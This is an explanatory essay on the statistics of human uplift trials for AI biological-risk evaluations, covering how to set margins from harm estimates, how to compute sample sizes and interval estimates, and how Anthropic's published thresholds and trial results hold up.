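Better models are an unlikely explanation, because both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The tasks were very different, though, since participants can hand in a model's answer to a written question but have to do laboratory work by hand. About 80% of the novices with AI in Zhang and colleagues' study asked for direct answers to key questions, and many would have scored higher by doing so more often. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the novices with AI averaged 25% and the models alone averaged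 49%.

Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, argue that untrained people are often held back more by a lack of skill than a lack of knowledge. Biologists call the know-how that comes from practice "tacit knowledge". But in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals may rely too heavily on inexperience to keep people safe.

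Bad advice also played a part. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined transcripts from the Active Site trial, found that the models frequently gave participants incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. This affects how long the result will last, because a newer model can correct bad advice more easily than it can replace practice. They also show that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026.

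A large uplift in planning can produce only a small absolute uplift in laboratory success. Suppose AI access raises the share of people with a correct plan from 5% to 18%, and one in ten of those with a correct plan can carry it out. If nobody succeeds without a correct plan, overall success rises from 0.5% to 1.8%. The risk ratio is still 3.6, but the difference is only 1.3 percentage points, and a trial of Active Site's size would on average produce about one success in the AI arm and probably none in the control arm.

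Now suppose 4% of the people without a correct plan succeed anyway, by trial and error. Overall success is then 4.3% without AI and 5.1% with it, a ratio of only 1.2. The written uplift is the same in both cases, but a correct plan now matters less to finishing the job.

Results can also differ between the stages of a single task. In the UK cyber trial, Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that the models gave people basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Their estimates of AI's effect on completing a whole chain were mostly non-significant.

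### Why a margin belongs to one kind of task

A developer might decide that tripling the number of novices who complete a laboratory project would be worrying. Applying the same threshold to written questions could be too strict. In the trial-and-error example, a 3.6-fold increase in correct plans raised completed projects by less than a fifth.

A margin of 3 on each question could also be too lenient, because ratios multiply across the steps of a project. If a model makes a correct answer 1.5 times as likely on each of five unrelated questions, it makes getting all five right 1.5⁵, or 7.6, times as likely. A developer who tested each question against that margin would clear the model, even though it made the whole project more than seven times as likely to succeed.

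Scoring rules also affect the result. Three of Zhang and colleagues' question sets use questions with several correct options, and an answer counts as accurate only if it selects exactly those options. This keeps the control arm's accuracy low, which makes a large ratio between the arms possible. Partial credit would raise both arms' scores and could shrink the ratio, even with no change in what participants knew.

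## How to set the smallest effect of concern

The margins in the tests above, such as 10 percentage points or a fivefold ratio, were examples. In a real trial someone has to choose the margin, and that choice can determine the conclusion. Active Site's laboratory trial ruled out a fivefold increase in novices completing the core sequence but not a doubling, so we can conclude that the models of mid-2025 gave no uplift of concern only if a doubling would not matter.

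Psychologists and drug regulators were the first to face the problem of setting a smallest effect of concern, or margin. *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* (Daniël Lakens, Anne Scheel and Peder Isager, 2018) separates objective reasons for a margin from subjective ones. An objective reason comes from outside the study, such as the smallest difference that people can notice. Subjective reasons include conventions, the size of earlier studies and the number of participants a researcher has the resources to recruit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), asks for a margin that reflects how well the existing drug works and how much of that benefit doctors would accept losing.

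In an uplift trial, the obvious objective reason is the harm that extra successes would cause.

### Working back from the harm

A threat model describes who might attempt an attack, how often, and what would follow if they succeeded. In its simplest form, it gives the harm that an AI system adds:

added expected harm = attempts × rise in success probability × harm per success

Dividing both sides by attempts and harm gives the largest rise that a decision-maker could tolerate:

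tolerable rise = tolerable added harm / (attempts × harm per success)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that people with access to the system make 20 serious attempts a year, that each success kills 500 people, and that a government would tolerate at most 100 added expected deaths a year. The tolerable rise in the success rate is 100 / (20 × 500) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point. If 1% of attempts would succeed without AI, the system may raise that to at most 2%.

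The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Change to the invented example | Tolerable rise |
|---|---|
| None | 1 point |
| 2 attempts a year instead of 20 | 10 points |
| 200 attempts a year instead of 20 | 0.1 points |
| The government tolerates 10 added deaths, not 100 | 0.1 points |
| One success in 100 kills a million people, not 500 | 0.05 points |

The last row shows why the formula needs the average harm rather than the typical harm. In that row, 99 out of 100 successes each kill 500 people, but the average is about 10,500, so the tolerable rise is 21 times smaller than if every success killed 500. Anyone who takes pandemics seriously will therefore get a very small margin, and it will depend mostly on a probability that nobody can measure.

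The formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If the system encouraged more people to try, and attempts rose from 20 to 40 while the success rate stayed at 1%, it would add 100 expected deaths. That equals the government's whole tolerance, even though there would be no uplift of the kind a trial measures.

The tolerable harm is a judgement about what risk is worth taking for the benefits of the system, so statistics cannot supply it. Because a developer gains from releasing a model and bears little of the harm from an attack, it has a reason to choose a high figure. Deriving the smallest effect of concern from that figure at least makes the figure visible, and a critic who disagrees can change it and see how the result changes.

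### From the real task to the trial's task

The tolerable rise applies to a complete attack. Researchers will not ask volunteers to carry one out, so they test a safer or shorter task and have to convert the margin to one for that task.

Suppose the trial covers one stage of the invented attack. In the control arm 20% complete it, and 5% of those who complete it would also manage everything else, which gives the real success rate of 1%. A real rate of 2% is the most the government will tolerate. If AI helps only with the tested stage, success in the AI arm can reach 40% before the real rate reaches 2%, so the margin is 20 points. Other assumptions about the remaining stages give very different margins:

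| Share who manage the rest, without AI | Share who manage the rest, with AI | Margin on the trial's task |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20 points |
| 5% | 8% | 5 points |
| 5% | 10% | 0 points |
| 20% | 20% | 5 points |
| 1% | 1% | None, because even 100% success would be tolerable |

In the third row, the system doubles people's chances of completing the stages that the trial leaves out. That doubling alone reaches the tolerance, so any uplift on the tested stage would exceed it.

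Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 acknowledges the same difficulty. (A system card is a developer's report on a model and its safety tests.) Anthropic is unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the real world, and its best estimates come from a probabilistic model that the card does not include. It calls written trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios, because real attackers also need materials, persistence and practical skill. It still applied a similar threshold to its written trial, to be conservative. This choice is conservative if AI helps more with writing a plan than with carrying it out. The second and third rows of the table show how the choice could go wrong if AI helps with both.

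### Anthropic's acquisition trial

Researchers can use a developer's stated threshold as the smallest effect of concern instead of deriving their own, but few developers have quantified human uplift. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic.

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, which could use extended thinking and research tools. Anthropic hired the participants through two contracting companies, SepalAI and Mercor. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

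By Anthropic's thresholds, an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, while an uplift of 5 times or more, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", would create significant additional risk. The 2.8 threshold is the margin for a non-superiority test, and the 5 threshold is the margin for a minimum-effect test. Using two margins makes sense because it leaves a range in which the developer has neither cleared the model nor shown it to be dangerous.

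| Group | Average score | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic also put the uplift from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, at 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric.

### An interval for the ratio

Anthropic published no interval for these ratios, and its section on the trial doesn't explain the plus-or-minus figures. They could be standard deviations, standard errors or half the width of a 95% confidence interval. The figures are the same in a revised version of the card, which includes corrections up to September 2025.

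The logarithmic method works for a ratio of averages too. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is

√((SE in the AI arm / 63)² + (SE in the control arm / 25)²)

Assume nine people per group. If the figures are standard deviations, each standard error is 13 / √9, or 4.3 points, and the formula gives 0.19. With so few people the multiplier is 2.12 instead of 1.96, and the 95% interval runs from 1.7 to 3.8. The three readings compare like this:

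| Meaning of the ± figures | Claude Opus 4 (ratio 2.53) | Claude Sonnet 4 (ratio 1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 1.7 to 3.8 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Half-widths of 95% intervals | 1.5 to 4.2 | 1.0 to 2.9 |
| Standard errors | 0.8 to 8.3 | 0.5 to 5.8 |

The bottom row is hard to believe because a standard error of 13 points with nine people implies a standard deviation of 39 points. If scores run from 0 to 100% and average 25%, they can hardly vary that much unless almost everyone scores close to 0 or 100%. Near-perfect scores seem unlikely in this trial because, according to Anthropic, every participant's plan contained a critical failure. The most natural reading is that the card's figures are standard deviations, though they could also be half-widths of confidence intervals.

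For Opus 4, the interval includes 2.8 however the reported figures are read. If they are standard deviations, a test of whether the uplift is below 2.8 gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the trial is far from ruling out an uplift of that size. Anthropic would have cleared the model if it had only compared 2.53 with 2.8. Instead it judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3", its name for the level of risk that calls for stronger safeguards, and it released Opus 4 with those safeguards. This was the right conclusion, although Anthropic published no test to support it. It also followed Anthropic's own rule, which required the stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Like a non-superiority test, this rule places the burden of proof on showing that the model is below the threshold.

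The evidence on Sonnet 4 is less clear. Anthropic concluded that the model did not meet the bar for stronger safeguards. If the figures are standard deviations, the interval's upper limit is 2.6, which supports that conclusion. If they are half-widths, the upper limit is 2.9, which does not support it, at least at the 2.5% level. Fieller's method, which tests each possible ratio of averages much as Koopman's tests each ratio of success rates, gives an upper limit of 2.7 if the figures are standard deviations. Anthropic ran this part of the trial on an early version of Sonnet 4 that it thought was probably less capable than the final one. It also had other evidence about Sonnet 4, including expert testing by Deloitte.

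### What the two levels could detect

Ho and Berg (2025) criticised these levels in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They could not tell where 2.8 and 5 came from, and the rubric behind the 25% baseline is secret. They also pointed out that five times 25% is 125%. The upper level therefore makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores.

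If 100% is the maximum score, the highest possible ratio in this trial was 4, so no model could have reached the fivefold level, however dangerous it was. The alternative level, a raw uplift of 0.8, was also out of reach if "raw uplift" means the difference in scores, because the AI group would have needed 105%. On this reading, the raw level is redundant, because a model reaches the fivefold level before it gains 80 points at any baseline below 20%, and can reach neither level at any baseline above 20%. The upper level can therefore be reached only when the control group does worse than it did here. The AI group could have reached the lower level with a score of 70%.

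Ho and Berg accept that secrecy about the rubric may keep dangerous details from spreading, but they doubt that this explains everything Anthropic left out. The range of possible scores would help nobody build a weapon. They point out that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, and that outsiders have to take the results on trust. They still consider Anthropic largely justified in adding the safeguards, because the evaluations could not rule out the risk.

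A ratio of scores also cannot be treated as a ratio of success rates, because a score of 63% does not mean a 63% chance of working. Every plan in this trial had a critical failure, so none of the three groups produced a workable plan. With nine people per group, the 95% interval for each group's success rate runs from 0 to 30%, so the trial provides little information about the rate used in the harm formula.

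### How Anthropic's levels have changed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a harder trial that Anthropic ran later that year. People with PhD-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Deloitte designed a rubric with 18 points at which a mistake counts as a critical failure. Anthropic registered in advance that it would be an important signal if the AI group averaged either more than twice the control group's average score or fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

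The ratio was 1.97. The AI group averaged 0.668, and a doubling required about 0.678. Anthropic did not publish the spread of these scores. If individual scores varied as much as in the acquisition trial, with a standard deviation of 13 points, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 1.5 to 2.6. The result would then be as compatible with a true ratio above 2 as with one below it. In its February 2026 report on the next model, Anthropic gave the average for Opus 4.5 as 0.61. The difference between the two reported averages is almost six times the amount by which the first fell short of a doubling.

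The February card also lowered the threshold for critical failures. After further analysis and talks with experts, Anthropic required an average below 1.8 instead of 4.5, and it set no threshold for the ratio. Two months later, Anthropic reported that people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which is below the old threshold but far above the new one.

A good argument for the change is that a single critical failure probably ruins a protocol, so what matters is how many people avoid all 18. As an illustration, if everyone had the same chance of failing at each point and the failures were independent, an average of 4.5 failures would mean that 0.6% of protocols had none, while an average of 1.8 would mean that 15% had none. The new level is closer to a point at which some people would write a workable protocol. Anthropic disclosed the change, and made it before publishing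 the Mythos Preview results. But by then it had seen several models approach the old level, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was correcting a mistake or loosening its standard. They could have checked if Anthropic had published how it derived the original level.

Anthropic used a different kind of threshold in another trial from February, in which 20 molecular biologists with PhDs designed new biological workflows. Anthropic registered in advance that it would look for "a significant difference" between the groups, with at least some participants fully succeeding. The people with AI scored roughly twice as high, but the expert graders did not broadly judge any plan likely to succeed. Requiring full successes is useful, but requiring significance is less so because a trial of 20 people can miss a large effect.

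When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, its table of biological evaluations no longer included the virology protocol trial. Instead, five teams of three wrote plans for catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. In a separate exercise on defending crops, experts estimated that pairs using Mythos 5 did in 16 hours what would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. This suggests a large time saving, but every pair had the model, so the comparison is with the experts' estimate rather than a control arm.

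### Thresholds in words

These numbers are based on commitments stated in words. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that Anthropic has since judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2.

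Other developers use similar language. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (revised April 2025) uses the phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) refers to uplift that results in additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google's wording is closest to the harm formula, but it doesn't specify a number either.

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" cannot serve as a margin, because two readers may attach very different numbers to them. Anthropic had this problem with Mythos Preview. It conceded that, on a very literal reading, the model and many others already gave "significant help" to the people CB-2 describes, because they make those people more productive. Anthropic had meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and it expected to rewrite the policy. A reader who took the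 threshold to be a 20% gain in productivity and one who took it to be access to such an expert would have run different trials, and would have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data.

### Asking experts

Experts can help turn a verbal threshold into a numeric one. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to work with the model and grade its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (rare insights that few experts in the world could offer). Anthropic would treat a median grade of 2 or higher as a meaningful signal for CB-1. For CB-2, at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would have to give a 4. The median grade was 2, and no expert gave a 4.

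This approach has a clear rule, and Anthropic applied strong safeguards to the model. But the experts graded how helpful the model seemed, with no control arm to show how they would have done without it. Several found that it helped most on subjects they knew least about. One warned that this could be because people miss errors outside their own field.

Experts can also set a margin for a trial. Researchers should ask them how large an uplift would convince them that the model needs stronger safeguards, rather than how large an uplift they expect. Somebody can expect a 15-point uplift, as the median forecaster did for Active Site's trial, and still consider 5 points alarming. It is also better to ask experts about the inputs to the harm formula than about the margin itself. An intelligence analyst may have a view on the number of attempts, and a virologist on the share of people who would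 manage the later stages, but neither has much basis for choosing between ratios of 2.8 and 5. Researchers should publish the spread of answers along with the median, because a margin on which experts differ by a factor of ten needs testing at several values.

### Comparing with an accepted technology

Drug regulators can start from a treatment that doctors already use. Under the FDA's method, researchers first estimate from past trials the effect that the existing drug can be relied on to have, called M1. They then decide how much of that effect would be acceptable to lose, which gives a smaller margin called M2, often half of M1. If the old drug reliably saves 10 patients in 100, a new one might be allowed to save up to 5 fewer per 100.

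An uplift researcher could reason in a similar way about search engines, but nobody measured their uplift in a trial or decided to accept the risk. Suppose that giving people the internet instead of a library had raised success at some task from 2% to 6%. The researcher could argue that society has lived with that 4-point uplift, so perhaps it would accept a further 2 points from AI. But people adopted the internet for other reasons, and the absence of a disaster so far may be due more to the small number of attempts than to the small uplift.

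Using the previous model as the accepted technology is dangerous because small increases can compound. Suppose a developer clears each new model if it multiplies success by no more than 1.3 compared with the last one. After ten releases, the uplift could be almost fourteenfold, although every model passed. Medical statisticians worry about the same drift when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the one before. In Anthropic's acquisition trial, Opus 4 produced an uplift of about 1.65 over Sonnet 3.7, compared with 2.53 over the internet.

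In principle, Anthropic measures uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, so the baseline doesn't drift as models improve. But its control groups used the internet as it was at the time of each trial. If that internet offered more help than it did in 2023, as it may have, the trials underestimate uplift relative to the 2023 baseline.

### What the trial can afford

The easiest way to set the smallest effect of concern is to base it on the budget. Researchers work out how many people they can recruit, then use the smallest uplift that a trial of that size could reliably rule out. Lakens, Scheel and Isager class this as a subjective justification. This method can make sense in basic psychology, where the question may be whether an effect is large enough for a laboratory with ordinary resources to study.

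Setting the smallest effect of concern at the smallest uplift a trial has the budget to rule out is unsuitable for a safety decision, because the threshold then depends on the budget rather than the harm. Suppose that 10% of people succeed at a task with or without AI. A trial with 50 people per arm has an 80% chance of ruling out an uplift of about 15 points at the 5% level. With 500 per arm, the figure is about 5 points. An uplift of 8 points would therefore be of no concern in the smaller trial but worrying in the larger one, even though the attackers, the model and the harm are the same.

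It also rewards the wrong behaviour, because the developer that spends least gets the most generous margin. The same objection applies to the "small telescopes" rule that psychologists use for replications, which sets the margin at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. That is a fair way to judge whether the original study was large enough to detect the effect it reported, but the size of an earlier study has no bearing on how many people an attack would kill.

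A trial's budget limits what it can show, and researchers should report that limit. If the threat model gives a margin of 2 points but the trial can rule out only uplifts of 15 points or more, they should report that the trial could not answer the question. The trial may still be worth running, since it could reveal a very large uplift.

### Ratio or percentage points

The fivefold ratio from Vaccaro and colleagues and the 15 percentage points from METR are examples, not official thresholds, but they show how much depends on the scale. This table gives the success rate with AI at which each margin is reached, along with Anthropic's lower level:

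| Success without AI | Ratio of 5 | Ratio of 2.8 | 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% (4 points) | 2.8% (1.8 points) | 16% (ratio 16) |
| 6.6% (Active Site's control arm) | 33% (26 points) | 18.5% (12 points) | 21.6% (ratio 3.3) |
| 30% | Impossible | 84% (54 points) | 45% (ratio 1.5) |

A fivefold margin and a 15-percentage-point margin are equal only when 3.75% of people succeed without AI. The fivefold margin is stricter below that baseline and looser above it. A rise from 1% to 8% exceeds the fivefold margin but is only 7 points, while a rise from 6.6% to 25% exceeds the 15-point margin but is less than fourfold. At a baseline of 30%, fivefold uplift would require a 150% success rate, so a developer's promise never to release a model with fivefold uplift would rule out nothing.

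For the real task, percentage points are the better measure, because the number of extra successes in the harm formula depends on the absolute rise. A rise from 0.001% to 0.005% is fivefold, but with 20 attempts a year it adds less than one success in a thousand years. For the trial's task, a ratio has the advantage that it can carry over to the real task when the percentage-point rise does not. In the invented attack, when AI helped with only the tested stage, success doubled both in the trial (from 20% to 40%) and in the real world (from 1% to 2%), although the rise was 20 points in the trial and only 1 point in the real world.

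To use this, a researcher has to convert the tolerable rise into a ratio, which requires knowing the real success rate without AI. If the tolerable rise is 1 percentage point, the ratio is 11 for a rate of 0.1%, 2 for a rate of 1%, and 1.2 for a rate of 5%. A margin of 5 would correspond to a rate of 0.25%. Nobody knows the real rate nearly this accurately, so choosing a ratio means assuming a rate, even if the researcher doesn't state it.

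Given this uncertainty, it is sensible to set margins for both the ratio and the difference in success rates and require the trial to pass both tests. Because it must pass both, each test can use the full 5% level (the intersection-union principle). The ratio margin guards against a large relative increase from a low baseline, and the difference margin guards against a large absolute increase from a high one. Active Site's core-sequence result would pass with a ratio margin of 2.8 and a difference margin of 15 percentage points, though nobody set those margins in advance. If only 1% of the control arm had succeeded, passing the ratio test would have required ruling out a rise of less than 2 percentage points, which a trial of 153 participants could not do.

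## How many participants a trial needs

Active Site's laboratory trial ruled out an uplift of 10 percentage points with 153 participants, but a threat model can easily lead to a margin of 1 or 2 points. Researchers can calculate before a trial how many participants a given margin requires. They first choose the power, which is the probability that the trial reaches a conclusion when that conclusion is true by a stated amount.

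### One formula, four aims

When the endpoint is success or failure, each arm needs about this many people:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / D²

Here p and q are the true success rates that researchers expect in the control arm and the AI arm. D is the distance between the true uplift and the uplift that the test is meant to reject. The significance level determines z₁, which is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%. The power determines z₂, which is 0.84 for 80% power, 1.28 for 90% and 1.645 for 95%.

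The formula follows from how the tests work. A one-sided test at 5% rejects a value only if the estimate lies at least 1.645 standard errors away from it. For the estimate to lie that far away in 90% of trials, the true uplift must be 1.28 standard errors further from the value, so D must equal 2.93 standard errors. The standard error shrinks as n grows, and solving for n gives the formula. Because the formula squares D, halving D quadruples the number of people needed.

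Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a free tool for planning clinical trials, uses this formula and credits it to a 1982 paper by W. C. Blackwelder on "proving the null hypothesis". The aims of an uplift trial differ mainly in what D stands for. These examples assume a 6.6% success rate in the control arm (Active Site's figure), a one-sided 5% test and 90% power:

| Aim | D | Example | People per arm |
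|---|---|---|---|
| Detect any uplift | True uplift | True uplift of 10 points | 172 |
| Rule out the margin | Margin minus true uplift | Margin of 10, true uplift of zero | 106 |
| Exceed the margin | True uplift minus margin | Margin of 10, true uplift of 20 | 220 |
| Reach a chosen interval width | Half the interval's width | 95% interval of ±10 points, true uplift of zero | 48 |

The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *Sample Size Calculator* treats the middle two aims as a single test, with a positive margin for one and a negative margin for the other. Zarathu, another online calculator, also allows arms of different sizes.

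Planning for an interval's width uses z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0, because there is no conclusion to reach and so no power to set. This takes far fewer people. With 48 people per arm, the 95% interval extends about 10 points either side of the estimate. If the true uplift is zero, the estimate will be above zero about half the time, which puts the upper limit above 10, so the trial has only about a 50% chance of ruling out an uplift of 10 points. A target width makes sense when nobody has agreed on a margin. An interval of ±5 points takes 190 people per arm, and one of ±2 points takes 1,185.

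A two-sided claim takes more participants than a one-sided claim because both of the tests in TOST have to pass. Showing that the effect lies within ±10 points takes 134 participants per arm if the true effect is zero, compared with 106 for the upper test alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues favour observation over formal testing. They see no objective way to find an optimal size for an observational study, but accept that a larger one is more likely to capture important interactions between people and AI systems. Researchers can still calculate how likely a study is to reveal a problem if they assume how common it is. If a model's bad advice causes one participant in ten to make a mistake, researchers who watch five people have a 41% chance of seeing it happen, and they need to watch 29 to have a 95% chance.

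### Why planning on zero uplift is optimistic

Ruling out a margin is easiest to plan if the true uplift is zero, because D is then the whole margin. Any real uplift uses up part of that distance. This table gives the number of people per arm for the same 6.6% control rate, one-sided 5% test and 90% power:

| True uplift | Rule out 10 points | Rule out 5 points | Rule out 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
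| 0 points | 106 | 423 | 2,640 |
| 1 point | 140 | 706 | 11,293 |
| 2 points | 188 | 1,335 | Not possible |
| 4 points | 373 | 13,395 | Not possible |

Sealed Envelope advises researchers to assume equal success rates in both arms unless they have good reason to think one treatment is better. That assumption makes sense when testing a copy of an existing medicine, but it is a poor fit for an uplift trial because the true effect is rarely zero, and forecasters expected a large one in Active Site's trial.

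Suppose researchers recruit 423 people per arm to rule out an uplift of 5 points, and the true uplift is 2 points. The trial should clear the model, since 2 is below 5, but the chance that it will is 50%, not 90%. Even with a true uplift of 1 point, the chance is only 73%. A sounder plan assumes a small positive uplift that the researchers consider plausible. They can then publish the power for several values of the true uplift, so that readers see how much the plan depends on that assumption.

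When the true uplift is just below the margin, no affordable trial will be large enough to clear the model. This is reasonable, because a model that adds 4 points is almost as worrying as one that adds 5.

### Rare successes

*Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* notes that, for a fixed margin in percentage points, a trial needs more people the closer the success rates are to 50%. Ruling out a 5-point rise takes 68 people per arm if 1% succeed in both arms, and 1,713 if half do. But if hardly anyone succeeds at the real task, a 5-point rise would be very large, so the margin has to be smaller, which increases the number of people needed.

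Suppose one person in a thousand succeeds without AI, and a doubling of that rate would be worrying, so the margin is 0.1 percentage points. If the true uplift is zero, a trial needs about 17,000 people per arm to rule out a doubling, and about 17 people in each arm would succeed.

Even that figure assumes that researchers know the baseline is 0.1%. If they don't, they have to test the ratio itself, which takes more participants because the control rate is also uncertain. By the logarithmic method, ruling out a risk ratio of 2 takes about 36,000 people per arm. At a control rate of 6.6%, ruling out a ratio of 2 still takes about twice as many people as ruling out a rise of 6.6 points (505 per arm rather than 243).

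Quartagno, Walker and colleagues, in *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials*, warn that a trial can quickly lose power if the control rate differs from the one its planners assumed. When the margin is an absolute difference, power drops if success is more common than expected. A trial with 423 people per arm has 90% power to rule out an increase of 5 percentage points if 6.6% of people succeed in both arms, but 57% power if 20% do. With a ratio margin, the trial loses power when success is rarer than expected, so 505 people per arm give only about 47% power to rule out a doubling if the success rate is 2%. Quartagno and colleagues propose that researchers fix a curve in advance that gives a margin for each possible control rate, so that they needn't choose a new margin after seeing the data.

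### How Active Site chose its sample size

To plan their trial, Hong and colleagues estimated success rates for the three core tasks using pilot simulations, and assumed a correlation of 0.4 between success at cell culture and success at virus production:

| Task | Assumed, control arm | Assumed, AI arm | Observed, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% |
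| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% |

The correlation means that participants who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the other, which raises the share expected to succeed at both. Without it, that share would be only 13% in the control arm, the product of the assumed success rates.

The researchers calculated that they needed about 75 people per arm to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4% with a one-sided 5% test and 90% power. The formula above gives 73, and a common variant that pools the two arms under the null hypothesis gives 75. They aimed for 160 participants to allow for dropouts and enrolled 153.

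The forecasters were less optimistic, with median predictions of 12% and 27%. At those rates, the trial would have needed about 116 people per arm for 90% power, and the number it enrolled would have given it about 77%. The forecasters still predicted that almost twice as many people in the control arm would finish as actually did.

As the table shows, the plan was nearly right about cell culture but badly wrong about the other two tasks. Hong and colleagues sensibly suggest larger pilot studies to estimate baseline rates, but rare successes are hard to measure in a pilot. If the true rate is 6.6%, a ten-person pilot has a 50% chance of producing no successes.

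After the trial, the researchers recalculated its power using the control arm's observed success rate of 6.6%. They estimated 36% power for an odds ratio of 2, which would raise success to 12.4%, and 73% for an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to 17.5%. So if AI access had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would probably have missed the effect. Both power estimates look slightly high. The simple formula gives 34% and 68%, and Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used for the main comparison, would give roughly 25% and 57%.

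The same number of people was better suited to ruling out an uplift of 10 percentage points. If the control rate is 6.6% and the true uplift is zero, a trial of this size has about an 80% chance of doing so, and a 34% chance of ruling out 5 points. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, asks researchers to be clear about what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have the power to show. Here, that means reporting the power to detect uplift separately from the power to rule it out.

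### What a larger trial would cost

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. By METR's estimates, the total falls between the costs of two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). At the same average cost per participant, a trial with 423 people per arm would cost about $10.5 million, and one with 2,640 per arm about $66 million.

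These estimates are probably too high, because a larger trial would not have to repeat the design work, which took four people more than a year. METR argues that most costs are fixed and that finding good staff is a bigger obstacle than money. It also says that giving participants another model is simple once they are in place. That is true if everyone in the AI arm can use every model, as in this trial, but a separate estimate for each model would require a full-size AI arm for each.

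### Getting more from each participant

Recruiting more people is the most expensive way to gain precision. Researchers can also collect more information from each participant or analyze their data more efficiently, but both alternatives require additional assumptions.

A graded score gives researchers more information than a pass or fail. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a study in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for simulated attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts scored the plans on 11-point and percentage scales without knowing which had involved a model. The researchers averaged four to six experts' ratings of each plan, which removes some of the noise from individual graders. In each domain, they compared about 45 people who had the model from the start with about 90 who did not,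 which is as precise as comparing two arms of 60.

With 60 people per arm and no correction for multiple tests, a one-sided 5% test has 90% power to detect a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve and 6.6% of the control group pass some high threshold, a shift of that size would raise the pass rate to about 16.6%. A trial that recorded only passes and fails would need 172 people per arm to detect this increase with the same power.

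Comparing average scores also assumes that a higher score means more danger at every point on the scale. AI access might turn hopeless plans into mediocre ones without producing any that would work, and the average score would still show uplift.

**Stepwise outcomes.** Recording how far each person gets can also reduce the number of participants needed. If 6.6% of the control group succeeds, detecting an odds ratio of 2 on a pass-or-fail endpoint takes about 415 people per arm by the standard formula for odds ratios. Recording which of five equally common stages each person reaches lowers that to about 112. The lower figure assumes that AI access multiplies the odds of getting further by the same factor at every stage, which was doubtful for Active Site's cloning task. Researchers also need a separate margin for progress.

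**Several tasks per person.** Because the same people tend to succeed at several tasks, five results from one person contain less information than five results from five people. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the correction for trials that randomise whole groups, such as schools or clinics, and it applies equally to a person who does several tasks. It multiplies the required number of results by

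1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With five tasks and a correlation of 0.4, the multiplier is 2.6. Ruling out 10 points would then take about 275 results per arm instead of 106, but these would come from only 55 people. Further tasks help less and less. At that correlation, no number of tasks makes one person worth more than 2.5 people who do one task each.

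This calculation assumes that the average uplift across tasks is what matters, and that researchers can guess the correlation before the trial.

A model with partial pooling can make the estimate for each task more precise by using the results from all the tasks. In Active Site's trial, pooling narrowed the interval for the core sequence's risk ratio, so that the upper limit was 3.4 times the lower limit instead of 11 times. Narrowing the interval that much by recruiting more people would have taken nearly four times as many participants. This comparison is rough, because one interval is a confidence interval and the other is a credible interval. Pooling also assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks, so it will understate the effect on a task where AI helps much more than it does on the others.

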